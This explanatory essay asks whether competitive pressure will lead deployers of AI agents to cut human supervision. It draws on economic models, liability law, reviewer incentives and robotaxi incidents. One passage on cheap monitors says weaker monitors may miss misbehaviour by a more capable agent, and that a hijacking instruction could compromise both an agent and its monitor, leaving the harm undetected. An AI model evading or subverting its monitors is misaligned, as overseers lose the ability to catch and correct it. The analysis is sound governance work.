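# Will competition to adopt less-supervised AI agents undercut human oversight?

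## The claim and where it comes from

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by taking actions, such as running code or sending payments, without a human specifying each step. For example, while a chatbot can explain a software bug, an agent can open the files, change the code, run the tests and try again if they fail. These agents began to move into daily use in 2026, according to Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026). Every firm or government office that adopts one must decide how closely people will supervise it, and many have rivals making the same decision. Some people in AI governance expect this competition to weaken human oversight, while others expect the law to prevent that, at least among competitors who obey it.

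The worry goes back at least to *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023. The paper describes hypothetical coding agents that write new code very fast but occasionally leave a serious security flaw. A software company believes that a competitor is using these agents without human supervision to build features quickly. It fears for its market share, so it does the same and skips the checks it would otherwise have made. Once enough firms do this, all of their codebases are vulnerable to serious cyberattack, even though each firm would have preferred to go slower.

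This is an adoption race, in which competitors take up AI agents faster, or with less checking, than each would choose if its rivals held back. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if each firm does better by skipping the checks whatever the others do. In the example, the company acts on what it thinks its competitor is doing, so a rumour could be enough to start a race. The agents are tempting because they are good on average, but they fail in rare and important cases, which a firm under pressure can miss or ignore.

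Firms might race on price as well as speed. Shavit and colleagues also discuss automatic monitoring, in which a second AI system reviews what the agent does. If the same model does both jobs, the computing cost of running the agent may double, and they expect this to pressure deployers in competitive markets to cut monitoring and undercut each other on price. All of this is reasoning about incentives. The coding example contains no data on real firms, only the claim that a company "may feel pressured".

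### Degrees of supervision

Human oversight means that people can follow what an AI system does, judge it, and stop or correct it. Supervision is the day-to-day oversight of a given agent: approving, watching, checking and interrupting. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) instead uses "supervision" as the umbrella term for control, which aims to prevent failures, and oversight, which mostly detects and remedies them. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or agent, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work. In the coding example, the deployer is the software company, which decides whether anyone reads the code before it ships.

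*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts degrees of supervision by the role the user keeps. It describes how an agent with the same model, tools and computer would handle the same request at each of five levels. The request is to help the user find out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Role of the user | How the work goes | What the user can still do |
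|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and drives the research; the agent suggests search queries, summarises reports and completes code | Everything; the agent takes no action without the user's say-so |
| Collaborator | User and agent share out the tasks and work in parallel | Edit the plan, and take over the agent's work at any time |
| Consultant | The agent plans and works for long stretches, asking for preferences and expert advice | Pause it and request changes, but not take over directly |
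| Approver | The agent decides almost everything, and turns to the user when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Approve or refuse |
| Observer | The agent does the whole job, up to the finished report | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

Lawyers and engineers more often speak of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a longer scale from earlier research, on which a human "off the loop" hears about the action afterwards and a human "out of the loop" has no part in it. The two vocabularies don't match exactly. An approver is in the loop only for actions that trigger a request, so the amount of supervision depends on how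 many actions do. An observer is on the loop in a limited sense, since they can correct the agent only by stopping everything.

A less-supervised agent is one that its deployer allows to take consequential actions with fewer human approvals or checks than before. This does not necessarily mean a loss of oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents execute long chains of them. It recommends a mix of approval at set points, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, matched to how risky and reversible the action is, and it accepts fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that risks to people grow as users cede more control. The two positions are compatible. A reduction in supervision would be worrying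 if the deployer relaxed the checks because a rival had done so, rather than because the agent had proved reliable.

That distinction only makes sense if somebody chooses how autonomous an agent is. Feng and colleagues argue that developers do, since they can build even a very capable agent to consult its user before each step. Autonomy, they argue, is therefore a design decision and not a by-product of capability. Cihon and colleagues inspected the source code of ten applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, which has a setting for whether an agent seeks human input always, only on when to stop, or never. They classified seven of the ten as never consulting the user, though all ten kept logs or displayed what the agents were doing. The applications' developers had mostly kept the framework's defaults. Ten open-source projects can't show what firms in general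 do (and several of them are platforms on which users can build agents of varying autonomy), but the study suggests that the degree of supervision can depend on a default setting that few developers revisit.

### The optimistic reply

Shavit and colleagues, whose white paper describes the race, also offer the beginnings of an answer to it. They want at least one person, company or other legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that someone always has a reason to prevent it. Optimists think existing law already provides much of this accountability.

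The claim's most likely source is Peter Cihon, one of the researchers behind the AutoGen study, who presented a poster at the 2nd Workshop on Generative AI and Law in July 2024. In *Chilling autonomy*, Cihon argues that policymakers can use existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cyber crime to steer development towards agents that allow appropriate human oversight, "in line with shared global values and commitments". AI:FAR's profile of him describes the project as an evaluation of existing legal mechanisms for keeping meaningful human control.

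Cihon's abstract does not mention races. The argument below is a reconstruction that carries the idea over to competing adopters, and Cihon may not hold every step of it:

1. Governments agree that humans should oversee AI.
2. Domestic law and regulators act on that agreement, so that an unsupervised agent exposes its deployer to damages, fines and court orders.
3. A law-abiding adopter therefore gains little by cutting supervision.
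4. So an adoption race that stays within the law is unlikely to erode human oversight.

The argument is appealing because it requires neither a new treaty nor unusually virtuous firms. It concerns the part of an agent's damage that its deployer pays for, through compensation, fines or lost business, which might be called the share of harm borne. The coding example implies that this share is small, because much of the damage from a cyberattack falls on customers. If the company expected to compensate all of them, it would have a strong reason to keep its human reviewers whatever its competitor did.

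The claim's starting point, that AI policy relies on human oversight, also has some support. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) collects 41 policy documents that provide official mandates or guidance on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Of these, 23 are proposed or enacted legislation, and all 41 predate the current generation of AI agents. Manheim and Homewood call reliance on oversight and control nearly universal in AI governance, citing American policy, the EU AI Act and the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

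Still, every step has its critics.

Manheim and Homewood dispute the claim that governments agree on human oversight. They argue that the term has no settled meaning in the texts that require it, so governments can all use it without agreeing on a standard.

Against the claim that domestic law acts on the agreement, The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* objects that tort law traditionally looks for a clear causal link between human intent and harm, which is hard to find when an agent does something that nobody programmed or anticipated. (Many scholars think existing liability rules inadequate for AI, as Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reports, though Herbosch traces their view to an assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive.)

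*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine agents' ability to work on their own, which is what makes them worth buying. This counts against the claim that a law-abiding adopter gains little from less supervision.

The objection to the conclusion is that a deployer can appoint the supervisor the law requires and still have nobody who would catch a serious error.

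The objection about gains seems the most serious for the argument as it stands. Dropping supervision is certain to save wages and time every month, while the legal costs come late and only if something goes wrong. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the incentive to stop hiring human supervisors as strong even where the law requires them. "Gains little" is true only if the legal costs are large and likely enough to outweigh the savings, and the reconstruction gives no amounts or probabilities.

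### What "lawful" leaves out

A lawful adoption race is one in which all parties obey current law. This excludes firms that run agents without a human overseer where a statute requires one, and firms that hide what their agents do. It also makes the conclusion only as strong as the law. If competing firms persuade a legislature to delay or weaken an oversight requirement, the race that follows is still lawful. The argument fits rival governments less well than rival firms, because no domestic court has jurisdiction over both governments.

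Often it is not yet clear whether a practice is lawful. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes a case in which an online marketplace tried to keep an AI agent off its platform. A district court issued a preliminary injunction against the agent under federal and Californian computer-crime statutes. It rejected, at least at that stage, the argument that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to access a site. The injunction is on hold pending an appeal, so a firm deploying a similar agent today could not be sure whether it was competing lawfully.

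A company can also comply with every legal duty that applies to it and still own an agent that does things that would be illegal if a human did them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Law-Following AI* that agents will be increasingly able to do such things as they progress. The optimistic argument is about the company's incentives, which constrain the agent only through whatever supervision they lead the company to keep.

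### Three ways to undercut oversight

In the simplest case, the deployer removes human approvals or checks, as the software company does when it stops reviewing code. The optimistic argument addresses this case most directly, because a court or regulator can establish after an accident that there was no human supervisor.

Oversight can also become nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but would not catch or stop a serious error. Shavit and colleagues note that a person with many decisions to approve must make each one quickly and so with less care, and they worry about reviewers becoming a "rubber stamp". Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a human as a formality, with no real provision for that person's judgment. Such a person may even be useful to the deployer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) borrows the term "liability sponge" for an overseer who takes responsibility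 for failures that they could not realistically have prevented. Legal pressure may therefore be partly ineffective, since a firm that fears liability has a reason to employ someone to take the blame as well as someone who can stop the agent.

Finally, people can lose the ability to supervise, even if every rule stays in force and everyone means to follow it. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time, with a small staff to handle the failures. A shared fault then takes down all of the chatbots, and loan approval stops because the staff is far too small to take over. Employees who had foreseen this would have struggled to justify the cost of a larger staff against a danger that never appeared in routine operation. Over time, people may also lose the skills needed to take over, and a business or public service may come to depend on an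 agent so heavily that switching it off would cause more disruption than anyone will accept. Shavit and colleagues compare this to trying to shut down the electric grid. A series of ordinary staffing decisions can lead to this without anyone breaking a law or deciding to give up oversight, and a competitor with a smaller payroll makes each decision easier to defend.

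## How rivalry gives a firm reason to drop supervision

A firm already has a reason to stop supervising its AI agent, because doing so saves wages and time. Rivalry adds a second reason, because a firm that supervises less can ship sooner or charge less, and so take customers from one that supervises more. A small model helps to show how much of the damage from its agent a firm would have to pay for before it kept its supervisors anyway.

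### A model with two firms

Two firms sell the same service, and each uses an agent to provide it. Each must either supervise its agent or drop supervision altogether. A firm that drops supervision saves its cost, *c*. It also gains *g*, the profit that it wins from a rival who still supervises, or avoids losing to a rival who has stopped. But its agent now has a probability *p* of causing a serious failure with damage *H*, and the firm pays a share *s* of that damage (the share of harm borne). Assume for now that supervision prevents every such failure. A firm that cares only about expected profit then drops supervision when

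*c* + *g* > *s* · *p* · *H*

Suppose, for illustration, that each firm earns 100 a year if both supervise, that *c* is 10 and *g* is 20, and that an unsupervised agent has a 5% chance each year of doing damage of 1,000. Expected harm, *p* · *H*, is then 50 a year.

| The firm | Its rival | The firm's expected profit | If *s* = 0.7 | If *s* = 0.4 | If *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervises | Supervises | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
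| Drops supervision | Supervises | 130 − 50*s* | 95 | 110 | 125 |
| Supervises | Drops supervision | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Drops supervision | Drops supervision | 110 − 50*s* | 75 | 90 | 105 |

A firm that drops supervision gains 30 and loses 50*s*, so its best choice changes at *s* = 0.6. Above 0.6 there is no race. At 0.7, for example, a firm that drops supervision ends up 5 worse off, whatever its rival does.

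Between 0.2 and 0.6, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.4, each earns 10 more by dropping supervision whatever the other does, so both drop it and end up with 90 instead of 100. Neither gains the 20 it hoped to win, because the other has dropped supervision too, so each saves 10 but faces an expected bill of 20. Both firms would welcome a rule requiring both to supervise.

Below 0.2, both firms gain when both drop supervision. At 0.1, each then earns 105, for a combined gain of 10, while outsiders bear an expected loss of 45 from each agent, or 90 in total. The firms would then have reason to lobby together against a common rule.

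A firm with no rival would have a *g* of zero and would drop supervision only if it paid a share of the damage below 0.2. In this example, then, competition leads a firm to drop supervision when its share is between 0.2 and 0.6, while below 0.2 the cause is weak liability, which would exist without competition. The optimistic argument holds only if the law and the market make a competing firm pay three times as large a share of the damage as a firm with no rival.

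There is good reason to think that *s* is often well below 1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to reduce them, and that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a competitive disadvantage. (How far customers, insurers and courts raise *s* is a matter for later sections.)

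If the two firms at *s* = 0.4 promised each other to keep their supervisors, the promise would probably not hold unless somebody could enforce it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a similar problem among firms that save money by automating jobs but reduce the demand on which all of them depend. Each firm bears only a fraction of the demand loss it causes, and that fraction shrinks as the number of firms grows. With enough firms, full automation is the best choice for each one whatever the others do, even if the lost demand outweighs the savings. That remains true even when all the firms acknowledge that restraint would be more profitable.

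The gain from rivalry can also drive behaviour without appearing in anyone's accounts. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models people who suffer a penalty if their output falls below the average. In equilibrium everyone keeps up and nobody incurs the penalty, but the threat of it leads them to adopt more AI than is good for them collectively. Job applications may be a real example. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, observe that it is rational for each applicant to use AI tools, but that applying has become so easy that many firms report several times more applications than in earlier years.

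### When supervision misses failures

So far we have assumed that supervision prevents all harm, which is generous. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that extended use of AI degrades the abilities that reliable oversight requires, and other evidence suggests that reviewers miss many errors.

Suppose instead that supervision catches half of the failures. A supervised agent then does expected harm of 25 a year and an unsupervised one does 50, so supervision saves the firm only 25*s*. The firm drops it when 30 > 25*s*, which means when *s* is below 1.2. Ordinary compensation can't raise *s* above 1, because at 1 the firm pays for all of the damage. The firm would have a reason to supervise only if it faced a further loss, such as a fine on top of damages or a large loss of business.

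When *s* is 1, each firm expects to earn 75 if both supervise and 60 if neither does. But a firm that drops supervision alone earns 80, and one that supervises alone earns 55. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma even though each pays for all the harm its agent causes. Supervision is still worthwhile for society, because it costs 10 and prevents expected harm of 25.

Making a firm pay for all the harm it causes, the textbook way to correct its incentives, can fail here because it corrects the firm's costs but leaves its benefit, *g*, overstated. The firm counts the full gain of 20, but most of that is its rival's loss, so society gains little or nothing. (If part of the gain comes from serving customers better, society gains that part too, and the case for supervision is weaker.) With these numbers, supervision must catch at least 60% of the expected harm for full compensation to be enough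 to protect it.

More reliable agents can create a similar gap. If supervision again catches everything, but an unsupervised agent has a 2% chance of failing instead of 5%, supervision prevents expected harm of 20 at a cost of 10, so it is still worthwhile for society. Yet a firm that pays in full for any harm gains 30 by dropping supervision and expects to pay only 20. The same is true for any failure rate between 1% and 3%. Below 1%, supervision costs more than the harm it prevents, so dropping it is sensible.

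### What the model leaves out

Real deployers can remove some approvals and keep others, so a race would probably be more likely to loosen oversight gradually than to end it suddenly. They also compete for years, while the firms in the model choose only once. A firm might keep its supervisors for as long as its rival did, if it could see what the rival was doing. Often it can't, because approval settings and review habits are internal.

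The model also assumes that a firm can pay what it owes. Damage of 1,000 is ten years' profit for a firm that earns 100 a year. If it has assets of 300, it can pay for at most a 0.3 share of the harm, whatever a court orders. That share is within the range where firms race. Firms with little to lose may therefore be the first to drop supervision, and better-funded competitors would then have to match their prices.

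The assumption most open to challenge is that a firm gains customers by supervising less. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which competition encourages safety instead. A provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The firms bear the cost of the chatbot's mistakes, through lost reputation or penalties, and mistakes increase with use. Extra safety training therefore lowers a firm's cost per sale, which lets it take business from its rivals. As a result, competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. In the terms used above, *s* is high and *g* is negative.

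This result is a good reason not to assume that competition always erodes safety, but it depends on conditions that human supervision of agents may not meet.

Tsoy deals with lower-impact errors that more training data steadily reduces, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that safety training never makes the AI less useful, but a human approval step does make an agent slower. A provider that invests more in safety than the industry would like can still invest too little for customers or bystanders. It may underinvest because its fees don't fully compensate it for the value of its safety work.

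### Rare failures and cheap monitoring

The firms in the model know how often their agents fail. Real firms may overlook rare failures, as Shavit and colleagues warn.

This could easily happen in the two-firm example. With a 5% chance of serious failure each year, an unsupervised agent has about a 77% chance of running for five years without one. A firm that pays 70% of any damage would expect to pay 35 a year, more than the 30 it would gain by dropping supervision, so it should keep its supervisors. But if it sees a rival go five years without a serious failure and concludes that the true chance is 2%, it expects to pay only 14 and drops them. Those five years may not even have been safe, since a security flaw can sit in a codebase for a long time before anyone exploits it.

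Price competition can also push firms to cut back on automatic monitoring, which Shavit and colleagues expect to cost even more if the monitor writes out its own reasoning about each output. Suppose an agent uses $1 of computing per task and its monitor uses another $1. A deployer with no monitor can make a profit charging $1.50, a price at which a deployer with one would lose money. Buyers who can't see the difference will tend to choose the cheaper service.

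A deployer under this pressure can keep the monitor but run it on a smaller model. This may work, because recognising a bad action can be easier than producing a good one, but the smaller model may also fail to catch misbehaviour by a more capable agent. Some risk remains even with a larger monitor, because a malicious instruction that hijacks the agent could also hijack the monitor that reads it, and the harm would then go undetected. Switching to a cheaper monitor looks like ordinary cost-cutting, so a race towards weaker oversight could begin this way without anyone deciding to supervise less.

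### The price of a vigilant reviewer

In the model, the cost of supervision, *c*, is fixed. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, argue that this cost rises as AI improves. A reviewer who almost never finds an error has little reason to look carefully, so a firm must pay more to keep the reviewer attentive. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

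Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, an AI produces an answer that may be wrong, and a human reviewer decides how much effort to spend checking it. More effort catches more errors but burdens the reviewer more. The employer can't observe the effort, so it bases pay on whether the final answers are correct, and pay can't be negative.

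Suppose that a careful check takes $1 worth of the reviewer's effort and catches every error. If the AI is wrong once in 20 tasks, checking raises the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points, so the reward for a correct answer must be at least $20 for the check to be worth the reviewer's effort. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 tasks, the reward must be at least $1,000. The employer pays this reward on nearly every task, because nearly every answer is correct. Checking only a random sample of answers doesn't help, because the reward per checked answer must then be larger.

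Yin and colleagues show that, when pay rises linearly with accuracy and the reviewer is neutral about risk, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to one divided by the error rate. More elaborate pay schemes might slow this growth. For these schemes they prove a weaker minimum, which for a risk-neutral reviewer rises with the logarithm of one divided by the error rate. If errors fall from one in 20 to one in 1,000, this minimum grows about 2.3 times, compared with 50 times under linear pay. It still grows without limit, so no scheme based only on accuracy can keep reviewers attentive at a bounded cost as errors become rarer.

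Knowledge at Wharton, the school's publication, lists three things a rational firm may do, even where people and AI working together would give the best results. It may limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps its reviewers engaged. A firm in an adoption race would find it hard to delay or to choose a worse product, so the remaining option is to rely on the AI alone.

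As a remedy for the paradox, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small fraction of tasks and paying a bonus to reviewers who correct them. In the example above, an employer could plant errors in one task out of 20 and pay $20 for each one corrected. Checking a task would then be worth $1 on average to the reviewer, however reliable the AI is, and the bonuses would cost the employer about the same. In simulations, the method cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data, compared with other methods.

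Those simulations relied on an assumption about how reviewers respond to pay, and they concerned data labelling. Planting a false payment or a dangerous code change among an agent's real actions would be harder, because the employer must make it look natural and stop it from taking effect if the reviewer approves it. Still, the result means that attentive supervision doesn't, in principle, become unaffordable as AI improves, although a less careful rival still avoids the cost.

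### When checking becomes the scarce resource

Money for reviewers is of limited use if there are too few people who can do the job. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which agents do more and more of the work and human checking becomes the bottleneck. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work.) The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and reusable knowledge grow. The cost of checking it is

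checker's wage × time until the true result appears ÷ checker's experience

A compiler reveals some coding errors within milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to succeed or fail. Somebody has to answer for the decision until then, so Catalini and colleagues count the delay as a cost even if the review itself is short.

In the model, firms automate a task when doing so costs less than a human wage, and they can afford to check it when checking costs less than a set budget. Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. As computing power grows without limit, the share of tasks that firms can profitably automate approaches 100%, but the share that people can afford to check doesn't grow with it.

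That share could even shrink. In the model, people gain experience by doing the work or practising on simulations, and that experience fades at a steady rate. If agents take over half of the hands-on work and nobody practises on simulations, people's experience eventually halves, and each check costs twice as much at the same wage. Wages may also rise faster with expertise than checking speed does, so hiring better experts wouldn't necessarily lower the cost.

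A deployer pays the full cost of its own checking, but others share the benefits, such as better tools and safety knowledge. It is also liable for only a fraction of the damage that unchecked agents do, and this fraction plays much the same role as *s* in the two-firm model. When the fraction is below 1, firms check less than would be best for society, and as it approaches zero, so does their checking effort. A firm's checking budget rises with its liability and with the number of agents it runs, and falls as the agents become better behaved.

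Some of this follows directly from the assumptions, because computing power in the basic model lowers the cost of automation but not the cost of human checking, so a gap between them must open. Catalini and colleagues take wages and the growth of computing power as given, and they illustrate the liability results without a full formal treatment. They also allow for forces that would narrow the gap, including tools that reveal errors sooner and simulated training for reviewers. Using AI to check AI would be cheap, but they warn that both systems may miss the same errors, so that measured checking improves while real oversight gets worse. How much of agents' work is hard to check is an empirical question. A program with good automated tests is probably much easier to check than a long-term business strategy.

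### Formal models of AI races

Economists were modelling races for patents by the late 1970s. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), is an early and influential application to AI. In its model, the value of finishing first can lead developers to sacrifice safety, and each developer makes a single, final decision. Some newer models let competitors respond to each other, and others are meant to estimate how much each cause contributes to a race.

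In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates two causes, the contest for a commercial prize (loosely, *g*) and the part of the danger that each lab leaves for the others to bear (loosely, a low *s*). In the model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe would destroy all three labs' stakes. Racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the probability is about 4%.

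Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of that gap in risk, but the figure depends on the order of removal. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Because Gan set the strength of the contest to make the labs race at an assumed speed, the model can't show how fast real labs would go. A more useful result for adopters is that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

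Competitors can sometimes restrain themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is high, a pattern of pausing and waiting is an equilibrium and racing is not. When it is low, racing is the only equilibrium. In between, both are equilibria, so the firms' expectations of each other matter. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

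Both conditions look unfavourable for the supervision of agents. An accident at one deployer will usually leave its rivals in business, and may send them customers, so they have less reason to hold back for their own protection. The exception would be a failure that discredited a whole industry or brought down systems that all its firms shared. Rivals also have trouble seeing how closely a deployer supervises its agents.

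How much the winner gains also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing countries, each of which gets a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 minus the winner's advantage for losing safely. If the advantage is small, a country gives up little by letting the other win. The same is true for firms in a market where a late adopter can easily catch up, since *g* is then small.

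These models all assume that competitors calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people actually behave by having pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices arose from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just from a taste for risk.

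*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind. An unsafe choice moves a company forward by 1.5 steps and a safe one by 1. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Unsafe choices also earn more in every round, but they increase the risk that the company will lose everything it has earned, including the prize. The company bears all of this risk itself, so raising *s* would not address it. A firm with lawyers and a risk committee may be more careful than a participant in an experiment. But if fear of falling behind affects managers in the same way, some firms will drop supervision even where the expected damages make keeping it the better choice.

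## How failures, customers and insurers push firms to keep supervision

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect many markets to work in the opposite way to the two-firm model, in which a firm wins customers by supervising less. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predict that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control of it mainly because of market forces. They argue that poorly controlled AI will be too prone to error "to make business sense".

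### Why careless adopters might lose

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can race to deploy AI with too little oversight. They describe races to the bottom on safety as extremely common in history, and give American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats and mines as examples. These companies could leave others to bear the cost of poor safety, and consumers couldn't easily judge safety. The races ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost. Their optimism therefore applies only to markets where someone has already made companies bear more of the cost of the harm they cause.

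Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, because a firm can't let an agent learn its job by making them. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One more complex tool, which the health-software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor write that firms will always be tempted to hand whole jobs to AI, but that the risk of failures like this will hold them back, and more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

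However, they don't expect a person to approve every action. They argue that this would lose most of the benefit of automation, so usually either the person starts approving actions without real review or the firm loses out to a less safe competitor. The controls they expect to last include audits, live monitoring, tight limits on what an agent can access and circuit breakers that stop it automatically. So even in this leading case for the market, they concede that competition will remove much human-in-the-loop supervision, and they predict that people will remain "on the loop", overseeing agents without approving each action.

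Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for governments to race. An accident with a carelessly adopted system mostly harms the country where it happens, so a government can't shift the harm onto outsiders as a company can. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. Their argument excludes military AI. They also accept that a government in a great-power contest might tolerate accidents at home to help its AI industry win, though they saw no sign of this in 2025.

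### Objections

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. In one study, 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their institutions, even though a hospital may deliberate for years over a sepsis tool. The group also describes a failure that users hardly punished. After an update, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owner took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions.

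The doctors' use of chatbots is better evidence of fast adoption than of lost oversight, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision. But it shows that an employer's caution may not matter much if its staff can adopt AI without permission.

A 2026 essay, *AI is not normal technology*, disputes the "business sense" claim. It argues that developers in a race can gain by tolerating errors if this makes them faster, and that a system needn't be error-prone to be dangerous, because one failure could be enough. The second objection seems more serious for deployers too. Customers can punish an agent that often gets things wrong, but they can overlook rare failures as easily as firms can.

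In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, members of both camps agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They also expected that, until AI can do virtually everything top humans can, industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced that AI is reliable. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks controls such as monitoring will fail after that point.

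In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor have since acknowledged that the American federal government is bad at the ordinary policymaking needed to make society more resilient, which is the approach they prefer. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but thinks that AI's risks justify restrictions on what companies may release. The government has not acted even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. If races end when regulation makes companies pay, they will last longer under a government that regulates slowly.

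### Driverless cars as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is driverless cars. They compare four companies and find that the safer ones did better in the market. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, Cruise was more aggressive and shut down, Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. They think safety helped cause these outcomes and credit regulation with a "small but helpful" role, though the details suggest its role was larger.

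In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road near Phoenix, even though the company had put a safety driver in the car to supervise it. The software failed to classify the woman consistently, and the car's automatic braking was off. According to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars*, the safety driver was allegedly watching a television show on her phone and braked too late.

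Cruise ran taxis in San Francisco without a human driver. In 2023, days after the city got all-day, paid driverless taxis, one of Cruise's cars collided with an emergency vehicle, according to Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI*. That October, another Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a street, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits before customers had much chance to abandon the service. Narayanan and Kapoor call the loss of the licence a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo.

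Waymo's cars also drive with nobody at the wheel, but remote staff can confirm what to do when a car sends a request. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many requests arrived at once that the staff couldn't keep up, and stalled robotaxis added to the gridlock, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). The white paper's hypothetical lender had the same problem when all its chatbots failed together.

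Events in 2026 are a harder test of the argument, because Waymo is the careful company in the comparison. In May it paused freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. In November three of its cars entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that on 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in California until the company shows it has fixed the problem. The order in effect brings back the human supervisor on those freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets too, but said it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

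Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV could do this without closing the whole service because rules it adopted in April allow targeted restrictions. A limited penalty is probably easier for a regulator to use than one that shuts a company down. Still, penalties and recalls don't guarantee a repair. The federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether a 2025 software fix stopped Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses. Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, though Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

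There is much less evidence of pressure from customers. Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) calls it the virtually undisputed leader in robotaxis. Riders may be judging sensibly, since the newspaper's own analysis found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. But the DMV was concerned about construction workers, who can't protect themselves by choosing a different taxi.

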